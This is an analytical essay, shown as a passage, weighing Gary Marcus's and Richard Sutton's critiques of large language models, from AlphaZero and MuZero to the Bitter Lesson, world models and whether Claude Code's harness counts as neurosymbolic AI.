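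He also compared these programs with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which had no rules, no game-specific representations and no tree search. He inferred that the board-game programs played so well partly because they had more innate structure. The inference is plausible but depends on a guess that the Atari system would have failed at Go. Marcus suspected that DeepMind had tried the system on Go and not reported the failure, but he offered no evidence.

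Sutton's reading explains why each program was better than the one before, since DeepMind kept removing human knowledge and the play kept improving. Marcus's reading explains what all the programs had in common, and it is a good answer to DeepMind's claim to have started from a blank slate. It is a weaker answer to Sutton, who in 2019 named search as one of the two general methods that scale, so building search into a program is consistent with his advice. The built-in rules, board and convolutional layers are harder to reconcile with it.

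DeepMind soon removed the rules as well. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which learns its own model of a game and uses it to search. The model predicts only what matters for planning: the reward, the best action and the value of the position. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given their rules, and set a new record across 57 Atari games.

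MuZero counts against Marcus on two points. In 2018 he wrote that DeepMind was unlikely to do as well if it took out more human knowledge, and called the observation apparently indisputable. He also expected that a system for both board games and Atari would need more innate machinery than the existing system for either. MuZero did need an added way to learn a model, but it needed less knowledge of the games. It kept tree search, so it weakens his case for innate knowledge but not his case for innate algorithms.

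MuZero learns a model and then plans with it, which is also a slight problem for Sutton, who told Sequoia Capital that the field had no system that did this. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions that the system has discovered for itself, which is easier to defend.

Marcus also objects that people can play on a board of a different size, try to lose on purpose or say whether a position is symmetrical, while AlphaZero could do none of this without retraining. This objection still applies to MuZero. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that AlphaZero's general design learned three games, but a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. When Patel raised the same limitation in MuZero, Sutton replied that its designers never set out to make one agent for all the games. In his view, chess and Atari are just different situations that a single agent might meet in a single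 world. He may be right in principle, but these programs don't demonstrate it.

### Closed and open-ended problems

In 2020 Marcus criticized *The Bitter Lesson* by name, arguing that Sutton's cases all come from closed-ended domains, such as games, speech recognition and object classification, whereas common sense is open-ended. Winning at Go is very different from interpreting a news story, or from solving the problem that faced the Apollo 13 crew, who had to build an air filter from what they had on board as carbon dioxide built up in the cabin.

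The objection is particularly strong against the games. A game's rules determine who has won, and a program can generate as many practice games as needed. In 2026 Sutton himself grouped games with mathematics as cases where the rules are known in advance.

Marcus went on to predict that applying sheer computation to open-ended problems such as conversation would invariably give results too patchy to rely on. His evidence came from GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI. Given a prompt in which six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined, it put the number of frogs at seventeen. Given another in which someone had left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not collected them, it placed the clothes at "my mom's house". Marcus blamed the lack of an internal model for tracking people and things, and said that systems without detailed, structured models of the world would "forever resemble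 GPT-2".

That was too pessimistic about what training could do. Models can now count frogs and win gold medals at the mathematical olympiad without anyone having built in Marcus's ten primitives. Sutton, who had not expected this either, told Sequoia Capital that language had always been "a holdout for symbolic methods" until LLMs changed how people thought about it. Marcus can still argue that the models remain unreliable in less familiar situations, but the failures he chose in 2020 no longer support his case.

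### Whether LLMs fit the lesson

Sutton thinks LLMs are only partly a triumph for *The Bitter Lesson*, even if general methods succeeded at language. He told Patel in 2025 that LLMs clearly use massive computation, up to the limits of the internet, but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". The models improve as developers add more of that knowledge, which is how researchers experience the second of his four steps. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake LLMs, which would complete the pattern.

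By 2026 he had settled on calling LLMs both a positive and a negative example, positive because they let developers scale up enormously by simple means, and negative because the supply of human text is finite and will eventually hold them back. The scaling has already happened, but the limit is still mostly a forecast, since no system that learns from experience alone has yet matched LLMs at language.

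Rogers accepts that LLMs depend on human knowledge but explains the dependence differently. In her post, published on the blog track of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, she asks whose knowledge Sutton meant. His essay is about researchers who build their own understanding into a system. It doesn't cover knowledge that enters through the training data, which is how LLMs get nearly all of theirs. A chess program can generate games of uniform quality without human effort, but people have to write texts, and the quality of a text depends on why it was written. Rogers argues that scaling has therefore made LLMs more dependent on human-made knowledge while giving researchers less control over it.

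Rogers points out that some developers now choose training text by testing which selections raise scores on particular benchmarks. She likens this to old-fashioned AI, except that developers now collect hundreds of examples of each pattern instead of writing hundreds of patterns by hand. She doesn't think synthetic text avoids this dependence on people, because the model that generates it also learned from them.

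Rogers's argument works best for subjects where the thing to be learned is human knowledge itself, such as customs, news or what people mean by what they say. She makes an exception for physics and abstract logic. The exception matters because in mathematics and programming a computer can often check an answer, much as the rules of chess decide a game, and a model can then learn from its own attempts. Where no such check exists, Rogers thinks models will always depend on people. She disagrees with Sutton on this point. She worries that customers would suffer from the mistakes of a customer service chatbot that learned on the job, and she prefers methods that reward people for contributing good data.

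Marcus's formula helps explain why he and Sutton can criticise the same models from opposite directions. Marcus counts the text that an LLM trains on as experience, so for him the model has an enormous e and very little r or k. He sees it as close to a blank slate and faults it for lacking built-in structure such as variables and persistent objects. Sutton doesn't count the text as experience, because the model did not act and see what followed. He regards it as human knowledge that developers have put into the model, and he thinks they have put in too much.

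### Prior knowledge without hand-building

Sutton said in 2026 that prior knowledge and learning should be friends, but he had already made this concession in 2019. He wrote then that human knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other", but that in practice they tend to, because time spent on one is time not spent on the other and researchers become attached to the approach they have invested in. He told Sequoia Capital that people who loved existing knowledge had wanted it to win and so had played down learning.

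He also described how future machines might start with plenty of knowledge. Once one robot has learned about the world, its owners could copy it and let each copy keep learning. The copies would begin with a large k that no engineer had designed. This partly answers one of Marcus's best arguments, that it would be foolish to make every new system repeat much of a billion years of evolution. But the first robot would still have to acquire its ideas of objects and causes from experience.

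Marcus would give that first robot more innate knowledge, but he doesn't yet know which kinds. He conceded in 2018 that his case for innate knowledge was weaker than his criticism of DeepMind, because as far as he knew nobody had searched systematically for the kinds that help across a wide range of problems.

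## Does Sutton's criticism vindicate Marcus?

Marcus and Sutton would build very different machines, so Sutton's agreement can support Marcus only where their criticisms of LLMs overlap. Marcus also presented Sutton as a convert. A convert's agreement is more impressive than a longtime skeptic's, because the convert has presumably met evidence against his earlier belief.

### Sutton's record on LLMs

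Sutton was publicly sceptical of LLMs by February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT came out. In his first interview about Google's closure of the DeepMind laboratory he led in Edmonton, he called the models "the flavour of the month, or maybe the flavour of the decade". He did not see them as the most fruitful way to make fundamental progress (Snyder, *AI pioneer eyes new Alberta-based venture after parting ways with Google’s DeepMind*, 2023). That March, he said he thought people would see DeepMind's shift from RL towards LLMs as "a mistake in the long run", though he disclaimed any knowledge of what a business should do (Kennedy-Glans, *Edmonton AI guru Rich Sutton has lost his DeepMind*, 2023).

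Sutton continued to make this criticism over the next two years. Snyder's *AI pioneer Sutton partners with ex-Meta executive to counter industry ‘groupthink’* (2023) reports that in September 2023 he complained of "copycatting" in AI research and gave the infatuation with ChatGPT as an example. Amii's *Rich Sutton's New Path for AI* (2024) summarises a podcast in which he argued that the prevailing approach lacked long-term, adaptive learning. After winning the Turing Award in early 2025, he said of LLMs, "I don't think that's the direction that's going to lead to full intelligence" (BetaKit, *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”*). NUS News reported that in the Singapore lecture that June, he predicted that people would one day regard LLMs as a "momentary fixation of the world".

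Sutton's research programme had already left little room for LLMs before ChatGPT existed. In *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022) wanted agents to learn from ordinary experience instead of "special training sets" and human assistance. They also adopted a rule, temporal uniformity, under which an agent has no special training period and, if it learns at all, learns at every moment. An LLM that is pretrained and then keeps its weights fixed breaks this rule. Sutton and his coauthors acknowledged that their approach was contrary to current practice.

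Sutton came closest to endorsing LLMs in April 2025, five months before Marcus's post. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argued that imitating people "in isolation" probably could not produce superhuman intelligence in many important areas. But they thought that the move to learning from experience might already have begun, even for LLMs. They were happy for an agent to use an LLM's computations when planning. In a footnote, they accepted that an agent can adapt "in-context", without any change to its weights. Sutton dismissed this kind of adaptation when Patel raised it that September. Sutton put his name to these passages, though Silver, a former student of his who worked on AlphaGo, may have written them.

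Sutton may therefore have become more sceptical between April and September that developers can add RL to an LLM. That is a much smaller change than the one Marcus described. Sutton had never thought that LLMs were the route to general intelligence, so Gwern's objection on Hacker News was correct. "Patron saint of scaling" is closer to the truth, since Sutton favours methods that scale, but he has not changed his mind about them. The size of his audience and his public thanks to Marcus were new in September.

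### Comparing the two critiques

| Issue | Marcus | Sutton | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| World models | LLMs lack them, and designers should build in some of the structure they need | LLMs lack them, and an agent should learn its own by acting | Agreement on the lack, conflict over the remedy |
| Limits of prediction | Predicting words gives shallow, unreliable knowledge | Predicting words is different from predicting what will happen | Agreement, for different reasons |
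| Generalisation | Networks fail on unfamiliar inputs because they lack operations over variables | Nothing in gradient descent makes networks generalise well | Agreement on the problem, difference over the remedy |
| Goals | A small part of his case | The essence of intelligence | Difference |
| Human data | LLMs have too little built in before they meet the data | LLMs depend too much on what people already know | Direct conflict |
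| Built-in symbols | Necessary for reliable AI | A way of installing human knowledge, which general methods overtake | Direct conflict |

The conflict over symbols came up in the interview that Marcus welcomed. When Patel asked Sutton what had surprised him most in his career, Sutton recalled an old division in AI. Researchers used to call search and learning "weak" methods because they relied only on general principles, and called methods that drew on human knowledge, such as symbolic ones, "strong". Sutton said that the weak methods had "totally won". He found the success of LLMs surprising, but was gratified that simple principles had won again. Marcus, who was working from a tweet, could hardly have said all of this himself.

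Sutton objects to people choosing the symbols and building them into a system, not to symbols as such. He and Silver thought it highly unlikely that human language was the best medium for thought, and suggested that a system might discover better ones for itself, including symbolic ones.

Sutton and Marcus also agree less about world models than they seem to. In July 2026 Sutton told a conference in Shanghai that the industry was wrong to think of a world model as a low-level physics simulator. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (Hu Hanyan, 2026), a Chinese report of the talk, gives Sutton's example of a question that a proper model should answer: "If I take this job, will I be happy?" Marcus might well agree that a model should handle such questions. But Sutton also described three-dimensional space and the laws of physics as mere contents of our particular world, which an agent should discover for itself, whereas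 Marcus includes places, objects and their continuity in space and time among the things to build in.

### What expert agreement is worth

Marcus and Sutton both find LLMs insufficient, though they start from opposed premises. Marcus argues mainly from the mistakes that networks make and from research on infants, while Sutton argues from a theory of how agents learn. A flaw in one argument would not undermine the other, so their agreement is better evidence than the same opinion from two of Marcus's followers.

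But this evidence supports only the conclusion that Sutton and Marcus share. It can't support innate symbols, because Sutton reaches the conclusion without them and thinks they would do harm. If Sutton's standing gives weight to his opinion of LLMs, it also gives weight to his opinion of symbolic methods, which goes against Marcus. Sutton has not moved towards Marcus's remedy since. Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton had left Keen, the game programmer John Carmack's company, to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts.

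The conclusion Marcus and Sutton share is also fairly modest. Both reject the view that scaling LLMs is enough, but so do many people who build on LLMs. Patel told Sutton that people who favour LLMs would agree that most future computation will go into learning from experience, but that they expect to start from an LLM.

Marcus has also made predictions, and a prediction that comes true is different from an expert's endorsement. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, he offered to bet the blogger Scott Alexander that, if the new model had basically the same design as GPT-3 but more data, he and his co-author Ernest Davis would need only a day to find many failures in its physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander refused because he also expected them to succeed, so their success couldn't show which side was right.

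Their real disagreement was about what such failures meant. Marcus had called GPT-2 "a monumental experiment in Locke's hypothesis", the philosopher John Locke's idea that the mind starts as a blank slate, and judged that it had so far failed. Alexander replied that GPT-3, with about a hundred times as many weights, had done better than GPT-2 on Marcus's own kind of question, and that nobody could tell from one model's failures where the improvement would stop. He also asked a five-year-old the questions, and the child got 73% right, compared with GPT-3's 63%. One child's score is weak evidence, but it is a reason to be cautious about inferring from silly mistakes that a mind has no model of the world.

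On this question Alexander has had the better of it so far, since models can now count the frogs that defeated GPT-2.

### LeCun and Hassabis

Marcus's other two converts give him mixed support. Marcus calls Yann LeCun's critique of LLMs "very similar" to his own, but in 2017 LeCun rejected all ten of Marcus's innate primitives. If he still does, he is in much the same position as Sutton, who agrees with Marcus about what is wrong with LLMs but not about what to do instead. Sutton seems to regard LeCun as an ally on that second question too. Jin Yezi (2026), in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, an interview for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Sutton named LeCun's new company among those recently founded to pursue learning from experience.

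The evidence is weaker for Demis Hassabis. Marcus did not quote him in the September 2025 post. In the follow-up post that October, Marcus mentioned Hassabis only for publicly disputing an OpenAI researcher's exaggerated claims about mathematics. Hassabis could reject a rival's exaggerations without accepting Marcus's critique, and he runs a company that develops LLMs.

### Claude Code as a neurosymbolic system

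In December 2025 Marcus was still calling LLMs a "dress rehearsal" for AGI, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*. He said they lacked world models and that developers couldn't reliably make them follow instructions such as "don't hallucinate". By May 2026 he was claiming that a commercial success vindicated him, without needing Sutton's support.

The success was Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. It consists of a language model and a harness, the ordinary program code that gives the model tools, manages its context and directs or checks its steps. After the source code leaked, Marcus argued in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that the harness made Claude Code neurosymbolic, and that it worked so well because of this rather than scaling. In an X post of 12 May, Marcus (2026) counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic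 code in Claude Code, and called its success "complete vindication for everything I have said since 2001".

Marcus's main evidence is a file called print.ts, which he describes as a 3,167-line kernel that matches patterns, largely through a huge IF-THEN conditional with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. He takes it as proof that Anthropic didn't trust an LLM to match patterns reliably, and says the founders of symbolic AI would have recognised the method at once.

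These figures show that the code is complicated, but not what it contributes to the agent's work. Marcus doesn't say which patterns it matches or what would go wrong without it. Payroll software can have hundreds of branches too. The founders of symbolic AI wanted to represent knowledge and reason with it, which takes more than IF-THEN statements. Marcus calls the symbolic part of Claude Code "a mess". A commenter on the post cited a function of more than 3,000 lines as a sign that Claude can write code but isn't much good at designing programs. If Claude wrote that function, a language model produced some of the symbolic code that Marcus credits for Claude Code's success.

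The same reader pointed out that developers had surrounded these models with symbolic code almost from the start, and that OpenAI had used simple string matching to flag offensive text from GPT-3. This makes it hard to know what Marcus was predicting. If any such code stops a system from being a "pure LLM", then his verdict was already true before Sutton's interview. If a "pure LLM" can have some code around it, then Claude Code looks more like a success for LLMs than a defeat.

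Marcus denies that he has changed his position. When someone asked on X why he saw the use of harnesses as a failure, Marcus (2026) called it "absolute vindication" of his thirty-year argument that neurosymbolic tools must be part of the solution. His record supports him. In 2018 he counted AlphaZero's tree search as built-in structure, much as he now counts a harness, and in 2020 he proposed a hybrid of networks and symbols as the first of four steps. The other three were more knowledge, better reasoning and explicit models of the world, which he says are still to come. But the first step was the easiest to satisfy. The operations over variables that he wanted in 2020 were meant to change how a system generalises, whereas a harness can leave the network inside it unchanged.

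Alexander's old forecasts offer a test set in advance. He gave a 66% chance that the first AI most people accept as AGI would descend from GPT-3's kind of deep learning without a major shift towards the neurosymbolic systems Marcus talks about. He gave 40% to a stricter version, which ruled out every new paradigm but allowed the bare minimum needed to go beyond short strings of text, such as sensors, actuators and larger attention windows. A tool that lets a model edit files or run a program is a lot like an actuator. By that standard, much of Claude Code's harness would not count as a shift, though a component that did some of the reasoning itself might.

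### Separating the model from the harness

Marcus says that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling", but he offers no comparison to support this. Testing the claim would require running the same model with and without the harness, and older and newer models in the same harness.

Even then, it might be hard to divide the credit between the model and the harness. Suppose, with invented figures, that an older model finishes 10% of a set of programming jobs alone and 20% in the harness, while a newer one finishes 30% alone and 70% in the harness. The harness adds 10 points to the old model and 40 to the new one. Switching to the newer model adds 20 points without the harness and 50 with it. The harness would then matter a great deal, but mainly because the newer model was good enough to use it. Marcus partly concedes this in his post of 12 May, where he describes the symbolic code as "combined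 with a state-of-the-art LLM".

Marcus's choice between scaling and symbols also omits reinforcement learning, which is odd in an argument that began with Sutton. Silver and Sutton noted that models first learned to use tools mainly from human examples, and that developers had since come to rely more on letting agents run code and observe the results. A newer model may therefore be better at programming because it has practised, rather than because of its size or its harness. When a model runs a program, Marcus says that it is "asking symbolic AI to do an important part of the work", but Sutton could describe the same event as the model acting and observing the consequence.

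They disagree in the same way about mathematics. Marcus lists DeepMind's AlphaProof as a neurosymbolic success, and it does rely on a formal proving system that applies exact rules. Silver and Sutton present it as an early product of the era of experience. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, generated a hundred million more by working with the proving system, and reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Both accounts are accurate, and AlphaProof would probably have failed if it had lacked either the proving system or the learning from experience. But Silver and Sutton also cite an example from informal mathematics that fits Sutton's account better than Marcus's, in which the Chinese company DeepSeek gave a model the right incentives and let it develop its own strategies.

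Sutton has also welcomed agents. He told Jin in July 2026 that he was somewhat disappointed by the previous eight years because the industry had concentrated on human data, and that agents now gave it a chance to return to learning from experience. But as Marcus describes Claude Code, nothing in its 500,000 lines of code lets the model's weights change as it works, so it would pass Marcus's test and still fail the one Sutton cares about most.
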